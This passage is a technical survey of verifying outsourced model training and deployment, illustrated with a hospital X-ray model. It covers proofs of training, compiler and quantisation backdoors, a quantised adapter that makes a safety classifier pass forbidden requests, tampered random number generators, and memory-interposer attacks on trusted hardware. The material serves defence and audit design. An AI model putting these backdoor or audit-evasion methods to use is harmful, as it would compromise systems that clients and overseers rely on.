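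They don't prove that the tests are robust, and they say an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples. Liu and Sharma found the memory test unreliable when a trainer added data, because the model has still memorized all the examples it was supposed to be trained on. A contractor can plant a backdoor by adding data, so the hospital also needs reruns.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

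A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the trainer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the finished model. These commitments hide both and prevent the trainer from changing either later. The trainer then proves that the agreed training procedure, applied to this dataset, produced this model. It must be practically impossible to produce such a proof if the statement is false. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof hides the data and the weights but not the procedure.

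To make the proof, the trainer rewrites the training calculation as a large set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then uses random challenges to test whether the values satisfy the equations. The equations are combined so that even one false value almost certainly causes a challenge to fail. If the proof covers every step, this test will therefore almost certainly catch a dishonest step that 300 spot checks would miss.

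The obstacle to these proofs is the amount of computation and memory they need, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews. AI chips are built for quick, low-precision arithmetic, whereas many proofs need exact arithmetic with numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. Doing so for one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the system had to handle one layer at a time.

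*zkDL* (2023) could prove a training step in under a second for a network with 10 million parameters. The systems in the 2026 review that deal with training handle models with up to 13 billion. *VeriLoRA* (2025) can prove fine-tuning steps for models of that size when the fine-tuning uses LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. For models with 3–13 billion parameters, each proof took 122–249 seconds on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 steps would take 29 days.

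These systems also replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with a simplified version that the equations can express. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof doesn't cover the calculation the GPU performed. For the largest models, they propose a design that would use the GPU's real arithmetic and prove a random sample of steps. They estimate that it would slow training by less than 10% and take about three years to build, but the design still has 13 open problems.

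*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving the result of training instead of the process. The trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model did on them. The main parts of this proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted. The method is essentially an acceptance test for an auditor who is not allowed to see the weights, so it would miss a backdoor for the same reasons as any other test.

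The hospital owns the scans and receives the weights, so it has little need for a zero-knowledge proof that hides them. It would gain more by spending the money on reruns. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the trainer won't reveal the weights, or when a regulator has to check the training without seeing patients' data.

| Method | Trainer records | Client recomputes | Cost | Client still trusts |
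|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, data order, data signatures, settings | Segments with the largest updates | Storage, plus the reruns | That the tolerance and selection leave no room for forgery |
| Sealed record with random reruns (*ReplayAudit*) | Hash of every step, full checkpoints | Random steps, from the nearest checkpoint | Storage, plus the reruns | The steps it didn't check |
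| Exact reruns on any chip (*OPEN-1B*) | Hash of every step, checkpoints, data, code | Any step it chooses | Training about 5 times slower, or nearly 7 with hashing | RepOps, and other auditors for the remaining steps |
| Several trainers (*Verde*) | Hashes of checkpoints | Little, and only in a dispute | At least double | That one trainer is honest |
| Signed fingerprints (*Training Witnesses*) | Fingerprint of every step | Nothing, but it checks the certificate | Training up to 1.19 times slower | A program on the trainer's machine |
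| Data tests (Choi and colleagues) | Checkpoints, data, code, seeds | Errors on sampled examples, and a few segments | From 1.3% extra computing | That the trainer didn't add a little data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step (*VeriLoRA*) | Commitments and proofs | Nothing, but it checks the proofs | About 1,000 times the step itself | The cryptography, and that the equations match the real training |

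### A faithful run can still produce a bad model

These methods all compare the training with an agreed recipe, but they don't show that the recipe is safe. If an annotator has poisoned the labels, a contractor who trains faithfully on them will produce a backdoored model, and every rerun will match. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from ReplayAudit. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit doesn't remove biases from a model, although it establishes which data could have caused them.

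The same applies to a malicious design such as an architectural backdoor, because it is part of the model that both sides agreed to train. The model code that Li and colleagues used to steal secrets would also pass the check, because the client's rerun would run the same code and memorise the same secrets. The hospital therefore has to review the data, architecture and code before training begins, and record their hashes in the contract so that the contractor can't replace them later.

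Random numbers need the same treatment. The best-hidden backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed relies on doctored random numbers. If the log contains those numbers, a rerun will reproduce the backdoor exactly. The hospital should therefore specify the random number generator and choose the seed itself, after the contractor has committed to the data and code.

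## Compilers, number formats and random numbers as trusted components

Other software must convert the weights that passed the hospital's tests before they can run on its rented GPUs. Any program involved in the conversion can change how the model behaves. These programs are part of the toolchain, which consists of the libraries, compilers, converters and random number generators used to turn a model's design into a running system.

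For the X-ray model, an exporter writes the architecture and weights in a common format such as ONNX. A converter may then quantise the weights. A compiler rearranges the calculation to suit the GPU, for example by merging two operations so that the chip reads its memory less often. A runtime then loads the compiled model and runs it on the scans. Engineers usually expect these steps not to change the model's answers, so a hospital could easily make the mistake of testing only the file the contractor returned.

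### Backdoors that appear during compilation

An attacker who controls the compiler can put a backdoor into a clean model, as Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *ImpNet* (2022). Their compiler adds a small trigger detector to the instructions while it translates the model. The data, architecture and weights stay clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor. In tests on image and text models, the backdoor worked every time and did not reduce accuracy. In one compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. The researchers consider detecting the backdoor from the compiled model intractable in general, unless the client already knows the precise attack.

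*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that even an official, unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor, so getting the compiler from its official source and checking its signature does not rule out this attack. Compilers change the order of calculations, which causes the same kind of rounding differences as a change of chip does in training. For example, a compiler simplified ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) ÷ √1.0 to 0.1x + 0.2, which is equal on paper but can round differently. In the paper's measurements on ordinary models, these differences were under a millionth and never changed an answer.

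In the attack described by Chen and colleagues, the attacker supplies the model but does not tamper with the compiler. The model amplifies the tiny rounding difference introduced by compilation enough to change its answer, but only when the trigger is present. They tested this on six image models with three compilers, on both a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger worked about as often as chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models gave the same answer at least 99.9% of the time.

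The attacker can also target a particular system. A backdoor designed for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU worked 99.8% of the time on that system. On five other combinations of compiler and chip, it worked about 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. A client that searches for backdoors on an office computer could therefore miss one that works only on its rented servers.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular image models that they had not altered. For 31 of them, they found patterns that reliably made compilation change the model's answer. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the patterns were fairly large and the researchers searched for images on which the model's two leading answers were almost tied, which rarely happens with ordinary photographs.

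### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

Quantisation changes the weights much more than compilation changes the calculation. If a converter rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical after conversion. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well until somebody quantises it.

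*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with language models, which could, for example, begin to write insecure code after conversion. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops the attack further for common 8-bit and 4-bit formats. In both cases, the attacker controls the published weights but not the conversion, so a client that quantises the weights itself because it distrusts other people's files would still activate the harmful behaviour.

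An attacker may not need to supply the base model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes only an adapter, a small file of added weights that specialises a base model for a task. The client combines the adapter with a base model it has good reason to trust, tests the pair at full precision, and then quantises the base. The attacker doesn't know which quantisation method or settings the client will use.

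One of their adapters was meant to label requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. At full precision, it wrongly labelled 7% of requests on a forbidden subject as safe, the same share as an honest adapter. After quantisation with five common 4-bit methods, it labelled between 48% and 94% of them as safe, while an honest adapter did so for at most 10%. The subject of the request is enough to trigger the attack, without any unusual phrase. The tampered adapter's score on ordinary requests rose slightly after quantisation, so a client that checked only the average would have seen no sign of a problem.

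The attack was often still effective, but weaker, with settings the attacker had not prepared for. With three other 4-bit conversion tools, it succeeded in 40–78% of cases across three tasks. In 8-bit format, which is closer to the original, it succeeded in only 12–16%.

### Testing the model that will run

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose running the same labelled examples through the system before and after quantisation. For each kind of example, the client counts the answers that were right before and wrong after, so that improvements elsewhere can't offset new errors. With 60 examples of each kind, this audit rejected the tampered adapters in 99–100% of trials and honest ones in at most 4%. The client has to repeat the audit whenever it changes the conversion settings.

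The audit works well here because the attack affects a whole class of ordinary inputs. It would miss Chen and colleagues' backdoor because an ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Tests on the original model | Ordinary tests on the converted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpNet* | The compiler | Nothing to find | Miss it |
| Chen and colleagues | The model, but not the compiler | Miss it | Miss it |
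| Egashira and colleagues | The published weights | Miss it | Can catch it if they cover the harmful behaviour |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues | An adapter | Miss it | Catch it in 99–100% of trials |

The hospital should therefore run its acceptance tests on the final converted file, with the same compiler, settings and type of GPU as the live service. It should then record that file's hash, because the contractor's signature covers only the original file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap" in its title.

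The hospital can also look for backdoors with rare triggers by comparing the two versions while the system is in use. All four attacks leave the original model behaving normally, so a scan that activates one of them should get different answers from the original and the converted model. If the hospital takes 300 chest X-rays a day and the original needs two seconds for each on the hospital's own computer, the comparison takes ten minutes a day. A radiologist can look first at any scan on which the answers differ. This would take too much computation for a busy chatbot, and it can't detect a backdoor that was already active in the original weights.

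### Randomised smoothing

The toolchain also supplies random numbers, which some safety checks depend on. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can change a model's answer. Randomised smoothing puts a lower limit on how large such a change has to be. The client makes many copies of an image and adds normally distributed noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each pixel. The model classifies every copy, and the most common answer is used as the result.

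Let pA be the probability of the winning answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the winning answer. R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28.

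With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.90 and pB = 1 − pA = 0.10, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. If pA rises to 0.99, the radius becomes 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 49% of images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. A change of 0.5 is equivalent to altering one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

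The client can't know pA exactly, so it estimates a cautious lower limit from the noisy copies. The proof assumes that the noise follows the bell curve. If it doesn't, the copies may fall in places where the model is more consistent, which makes the estimate of pA and the radius too large.

### An attack through the random number generator

Dahiya and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain by controlling only the random number generator. In their example, an analyst looks for tanks in satellite images and uses the certified radius to decide which detections to rely on. An inflated radius makes a fragile detection look secure, while a reduced one makes the analyst abandon a sound detection or use more computation to confirm it.

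They used 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with σ = 0.25. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to choose the answer and 10,000 to estimate its probability. They first replaced the bell curve with different distributions. Uniform noise, for instance, reduced the number of correct answers from 374 to 140, a drop that an ordinary accuracy test would catch.

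The subtler attacks changed PCG64, the default random number generator in the Python library NumPy. PCG64 produces 64 random bits at a time, which NumPy converts into one normally distributed number. Eight bits choose a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the rest determine the position within the slice. The attackers altered one of these groups of bits, either in every number or only occasionally. Changing the sign or slice bits had a large effect, while changing the position bits had little.

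| Tampering | Largest increase in R | Images with R more than 1.5 times too large | Passes in NIST's frequency test (of 1,000) | Normality test on 5,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every negative number made positive | 81 times | 28% | 0 | Catches it |
| Every fifth negative number made positive | 18 times | 9% | 299 | Catches it |
| Every number moved towards the middle | 41 times | 26% | 0 | Catches it |
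| Every fifth number moved towards the middle | 6 times | 7% | 309 | Misses it |

The 81-fold figure and the claim that the attack is hard to detect describe different versions of the attack, although people often quote them together. The version that reached 81-fold failed all 1,000 runs of the frequency test, which checks whether a sequence has about as many ones as zeros, and lowered the number of correct answers from 374 to 314. The least detectable version reached at most 6-fold, and 369 of the 374 correct answers stayed correct.

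The maximum also describes a single image, probably one whose true radius was close to zero. Raising pA from 0.51 to 0.98, for example, multiplies R by about 82. The share of images with a seriously inflated radius is more informative. Cohen and colleagues had found that attacks succeed 17% of the time when changes can be up to 1.5 times the true radius, and 53% of the time when they can be up to twice the radius. Even the subtle versions therefore exposed some images to a real risk.

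The frequency test belongs to SP 800-22, a set of 15 statistical tests that NIST published for random number generators in cryptography. A good generator should pass each test in at least 980 of 1,000 runs. The figures in the table come from runs of one million bits, and at that length three of the tests caught all the attacks. But NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for those three, and the pass rates for the subtler attacks did not clearly fall until runs were longer than 100,000 bits.

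One million bits make 15,625 numbers of 64 bits each, about half of them negative. Changing the sign of every fifth negative number removes about 1,560 ones from the sequence. The number of ones in an untampered sequence of this length typically varies by about 500, so the loss stands out. In 10,000 bits, the same tampering removes about 16 ones, which is hard to detect because the normal variation is about 50.

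Dahiya and colleagues recommend also testing the normally distributed numbers, in samples of about 100,000. They recommend using several tests because each was sensitive to different attacks. At that sample size, one of the six tests they tried also rejected the untouched generator. The whole NIST suite takes hours, so the client can't run it continuously.

### When the standard was the weakness

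Dahiya and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the random number generator. They defend this strong assumption with the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed NIST to include in a cryptography standard. It appeared in a draft in 2004, and researchers had raised concerns by 2005, before the first official version. The company RSA nevertheless made it the default in its BSAFE security library.

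The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who had chosen the points to have a relation known only to them could work out the generator's internal state from a short piece of its output and predict the output that followed. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirmed that the NSA had a programme, Bullrun, to covertly weaken encryption standards. NIST later withdrew the generator.

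A company that followed the standard exactly also got the weakness, and an auditor checking for compliance would have approved the result. Statistical tests could not have revealed that somebody knew the relation between the points. The weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG was therefore harder to detect through testing than the one in the tampered PCG64, whose numbers have the wrong distribution and fail a long enough test.

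Random numbers must be unpredictable for cryptography and have the right distribution for randomised smoothing. Dahiya and colleagues describe PCG64 as cryptographically secure and certified by NIST, apparently because it passes NIST's statistical tests, but NIST warns against using those tests to certify a generator. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) rightly separates unpredictability from having the right distribution, and classifies all of NumPy's generators, including PCG64, as not cryptographically secure.

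NIST decided in April 2022 to revise SP 800-22, but Prabhu and colleagues still cite the 2010 edition in their 2026 paper. A client should therefore not assume that a new version has fixed the minimum lengths or added tests for machine learning. The client's contract should state the number of bits and the distribution to test, because "passes SP 800-22" specifies neither.

### Random numbers in common machine learning software

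Prabhu and colleagues surveyed the random number generators in 13 frameworks and libraries and found little agreement on how to choose a seed. Keras, a popular library for building models, uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. This makes experiments easy to repeat, but it also lets anyone reproduce the sequence.

Predictable random numbers do the most harm in differential privacy, a method that adds noise to a calculation so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included. An attacker who can reproduce the noise can subtract it. One library for training models across many organisations seeds its random number generator from the server's clock. If an attacker knows the server's start time to within ten seconds, and the clock counts in microseconds, there are only ten million seeds to try. A tool for auditing differential privacy did not distinguish secure generators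 from insecure ones.

As a defence, Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, which finds the functions in a library that use random numbers and replaces the insecure ones while the program runs. In its simpler mode, it enforces fixed rules, such as taking seeds from the operating system. This lengthened one pass through the training data by 47%, from 15 to 22 seconds. For training with differential privacy, which is already slower, the overhead was 16.5%.

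The other mode tests the numbers as the program produces them. In this mode, ordinary training took 132 seconds. Training with differential privacy took 108 seconds instead of 55, even though the researchers ran the tests in parallel and checked only one sequence in ten. Each test uses only 100 numbers, so it will catch a crude substitution more reliably than the subtle changes in Dahiya and colleagues' experiment. It also raises a warning when the result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so an untampered generator will cause about one false alarm per hundred tests.

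Image generators give an attacker more direct control. They start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the user's prompt. In *DiffusionHijack*, You, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the function that supplies the noise, as a malicious package could. When the attacker knew the prompt in advance, three versions of the Stable Diffusion model produced the attacker's exact chosen image in every trial. The attack left the official weights unchanged, so their hashes and signatures would have been valid.

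An attacker who didn't know the prompt had much less influence. On a scale where 1 means identical images, the similarity was 0.22–0.28, compared with 0.07–0.11 when the defence was on. You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable by existing audits of models and content. But a client could notice it if the same prompt produced the same picture twice, unless the attacker had limited the attack to a prompt the client didn't try.

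Their defence is a hardware generator that uses quantum effects and passes its noise directly to the model. It restored normal variety with negligible delay. The protection probably came from bypassing the tampered function, so an ordinary generator that the attacker did not control should have worked too. Malicious code on the same machine could still replace the hardware's numbers after they arrive.

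The hospital also can't use unpredictable random numbers from hardware everywhere, because rerunning its contractor's training requires a repeatable generator. It should keep the unpredictable source for privacy noise, and require a test of the random numbers' distribution for any safety certificate.

### Ways to reduce the trust

A reproducible build gives exactly the same file whenever anyone builds the same source code with the same tools and settings. If the hospital and an independent firm both build the runtime and compare hashes, a mismatch would expose an attacker who had tampered with the build on only one of their machines. The hospital can often check quantisation in the same way, but some methods use sample data to choose how to round, so the record has to include that data. Matching hashes don't rule out malicious code in the source or the shared compiler.

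A client can check for a compromised compiler by compiling the model with two independent toolchains. The compiled files will differ, so the client has to compare the two versions' predictions. The backdoor aimed at PyTorch's compiler would make them disagree on a scan containing the trigger, because it rarely worked with other compilers. But another of Chen and colleagues' backdoors worked with every combination of compiler and chip they tried. Comparing the compiled model with the uncompiled one is therefore safer, where practical.

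Formal verification can remove some errors that tests miss. An engineer states a property precisely and writes a mathematical proof that a program has it, and a small program then checks the proof. For example, a verified compiler always either translates a valid program correctly or reports an error, as Dahiya and colleagues explain.

A proof covers only its stated property, so a client relying on one has to read what that property is. The client also has to trust the proof checker and the compiler used on the verified code. Chen and colleagues note that existing verification methods for machine learning compilers mainly check for logical errors and don't cover rounding differences, which are often unavoidable.

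Random number generators are short programs, so they are good candidates for verification. The hospital could ask for a proof that the code implements a named algorithm and converts its output to the right distribution. It would still need a reason to trust the algorithm, since even a correct implementation of Dual_EC_DRBG would have contained the backdoor.

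## What trusted hardware does and does not guarantee

The hospital can compile its X-ray model, test it and record its hash, but the administrators of an ordinary rented server can read the scans in memory or load a different model. A hash check on that server doesn't prevent them from swapping the model, because they also control the software that performs the check.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and operator. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. Together, isolation and attestation are meant to let a client rent a computer without trusting the people who run it.

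Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine among customers, can normally read everything in their virtual machines. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

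### How attestation works

Suppose the hospital encrypts its weights, stores the file on the host's disks and keeps the key. It wants to release the key only to a protected virtual machine that runs the right software.

1. During manufacturing, the chip acquires a secret that is unique to it and that ordinary software can't read. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The resulting hash is called the measurement.
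3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, a random number that the hospital has just sent, and a new public key from the program inside.
4. The hospital checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificate, that the random number is its own, and that the measurement matches the software it approved.
5. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the key to its weights with the program's public key and sends it. The program decrypts the weights and begins to accept scans.

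The random number stops the host from reusing an old report. To know the right measurement in advance, the hospital needs a reproducible build of the software or has to trust the value the supplier provides.

The report identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved runtime contains a backdoor, the measurement will still match and the hospital will release its key. The measurement also covers only what the processor loads at the start, so the approved program should check the hash of the weights before it uses them.

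### Extending the protection to GPUs

NVIDIA introduced a confidential-computing mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how it works from patents, open-source drivers and experiments, because NVIDIA has published few details. The GPU has its own key and signs its own report, but it must work with a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

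Scans and weights travel from the CPU to the GPU over PCIe, a connection the host can tap. The virtual machine encrypts them and puts them in a buffer that the host can see. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Answers return the same way.

A firewall in the GPU keeps the host out of the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tried to read roughly 4.2 million register positions on an H100. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the exposed values were harmless.

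The researchers also found that the GPU's driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves much of the accompanying information readable. The host can follow the progress of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. The time a transfer takes can also reveal its size. A host could therefore probably learn when the hospital analyses a scan, but not what the scan shows. The researchers could not assess the transfers made by CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, because its software is closed-source.

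NVIDIA's H100 GPU doesn't encrypt its memory or the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The memory would be difficult to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor. Because the links are unencrypted, a client that uses several H100s has to encrypt the traffic between them and send it through the host. The next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both the memory and the links.

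*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with confidential computing on and off. With it on, well-configured language models answered 1–3% more slowly, while models on standard software lost 30–40% of their speed. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. The paper assumes that the protection works and doesn't measure the time needed for attestation. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low figures.

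Calculation on the GPU barely slowed down. The delay comes from communication, because each task the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. If a model needs 185 tasks per step, each step takes about 2.2 milliseconds longer, though software that combines the tasks avoids most of this delay. In training, the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. The hospital, with 300 X-rays a day, could accept even the worst of these slowdowns, but the operator of a busy chatbot would have to configure its software carefully.

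### What the client still has to trust

A client that relies on attestation no longer has to trust the host's administrators, but its trusted computing base still includes:

- the chip's designer, who may have made a mistake or left a way in
- the manufacturer, who could alter the circuits or copy the keys
- the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip's security functions
- the attestation service, which could approve the wrong software or fail to revoke a stolen key
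- the program inside, which could leak the scans itself.

NVIDIA designs the H100, signs its firmware, publishes the hashes that a correct GPU should report, and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. So these checks give the hospital little protection if NVIDIA makes a serious mistake.

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) is a good model for writing such assumptions down. It describes how researchers from Microsoft and Graphcore added a TEE to Graphcore's AI chip, lists what the TEE's security depends on, and explains which assumptions a client or a later version of the chip could remove.

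| Assumption | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can extract secrets from the chip packages or corrupt them | No remedy offered |
| The compiler translates the model correctly | Everyone involved compiles it and compares the results |
| The board's control chip, and its wiring to the security chip and the processor, are sound | Build the security functions into the processor |
| Nobody taps the links between processors | Encrypt the links |
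| Nobody learns secrets from timing, power use or traffic patterns | Mostly out of scope |
| The host keeps the service running | Out of scope |

Vaswani and colleagues assume that attackers control manufacturing and assembly once the design is finished, including firmware loading. The security chip in their Graphcore design therefore generates its own secret when it first starts, and not even the manufacturer sees it. NVIDIA burns a key into each GPU during manufacturing, so its clients have to trust that nobody kept a copy. The Graphcore design still depends on the finished chip packages being trustworthy, so it does not protect against a malicious circuit inside one.

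The hospital and its contractor could also use the design. The contractor would upload its training program and the hospital its scans, both encrypted. Both parties would check the chip's report before releasing their keys, and the program would then train on the scans without the contractor seeing them. In tests, the protection slowed training by less than 5%, far less than a zero-knowledge proof would. But the program could still hide scans in the weights, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues, so only the hospital should be able to decrypt the finished model.

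### Attacks through the memory slots

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its slot, where it can record or change the data passing through. Researchers once estimated that such a setup cost about $170,000. Since 2025, several teams have broken trusted execution environments (TEEs) with interposers that cost far less.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. If a location holds only "yes" or "no", an observer sees two different encrypted texts there, and once they learn which is which, they can read the value from then on. An attacker can use the same method on the values a processor handles while signing, and work out the signing key.

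SGX on older personal computers did not have this weakness. Intel dropped the stronger method when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail*. Graphcore's chip avoids the problem by keeping its working data in about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory. At two bytes per weight, that memory holds at most 450 million weights, which would be enough for an X-ray model but not for a large language model.

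Battering RAM uses an interposer to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), the interposer behaves normally until someone flips a switch, so it passes the start-up checks. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, puts the cost at less than 50 euros. WireTap, by a different team, only observes memory traffic. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a cost range of $50 to $1,000 for the two devices.

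TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, the newer type of server memory. Chuang and colleagues attacked a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date and extracted a key that Intel uses to certify attestation. With this key, they could sign a false report for any software on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with no protection in place, by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer as their own. This worked without breaking the GPU because the client relies on the CPU's report, which they could forge, to know which machine the GPU belongs to.

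The DDRop attack followed in September 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, so the encryption does not reveal that it is out of date. On TDX, they used this to replace the measurement of their own malicious virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. They could also turn on a debugging mode in someone else's virtual machine, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory.

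| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost of parts | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP; could read and change SGX memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer that only listens | Up to $1,000 | SGX, including its attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys inside an SEV-SNP machine |
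| DDRop (2026) | One short visit, then control of the host's software | $159 | TDX attestation and memory; can also interfere with SEV-SNP machines |

The figures exclude the researchers' skill and time. But the DDRop team has published its circuit designs and firmware, so the next attacker needs less skill and time.

The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption is not meant to protect against WireTap and Battering RAM, and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption in existing processors through an update.

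Intel recommended a stricter memory setting, called cryptographic integrity, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this setting would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. A client that sent its scans to that machine would still expose them to the attacker.

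### Attacks that need only software

Manufacturers can't treat attacks by the host's own software as out of scope, since stopping them is the main purpose of a TEE. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP by a malicious hypervisor. While AMD's security processor sets up the memory protections, the hypervisor diverts the processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The set-up appears to succeed but leaves out important protections, so the hypervisor can read and change memory that should be protected, or forge attestation reports.

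Another attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software recover data from SEV-SNP machines through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD has registered it as a vulnerability. A client can reduce its exposure to such flaws by accepting reports only from machines with current firmware, but this works only if the chip's keys stay secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Once an attacker has that secret, updating the chip later can't make its reports trustworthy again.

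### When the provider owns the building

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company that owns its servers and worries about hackers. It is harder to accept for a hospital that wants protection from its host, because the host decides who can open the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three groups of possible attackers: technicians and contractors with access to the racks, people who handle the equipment in transit, and authorities who compel access.

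The GPU's threat model can also mislead clients about physical attacks. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, NVIDIA's model assumes an attacker with physical access to the host machine and excludes only sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip package. But the GPU depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and AMD's threat model for that virtual machine excludes all physical attacks. The hospital therefore has to read the CPU maker's exclusions as well as NVIDIA's.

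TEEs still have considerable value in a well-guarded building. *TEE Anchor* points out that large cloud providers' data centres are harder to attack in this way. DDRop requires an attacker to install an interposer and control the server's software. An intruder who steals an administrator's password from another country can't install the interposer, and a technician who can install it may not control the software. At a small firm that rents out GPUs from its own premises, one person may be able to do both.

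Trusted hardware can't protect a client's data if the data goes to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. An attacker could let the client check a genuine server and then divert its connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects products in use, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

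The hospital should therefore also check which machine it has reached. Intel says owners can identify the processors they control by their certificates. The host could give the hospital a list of the processors in a named data centre, and the hospital would reject reports from any other processor. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing similar lists. The list must come from someone the hospital trusts, and it doesn't help if an attacker has already extracted a key from a listed processor.

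### Faults in GPU memory

Other customers can attack remotely. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and rapidly and repeatedly reading the same rows can disturb neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it in GPU memory. Their attacker is an ordinary user who takes turns with the victim on the same GPU.

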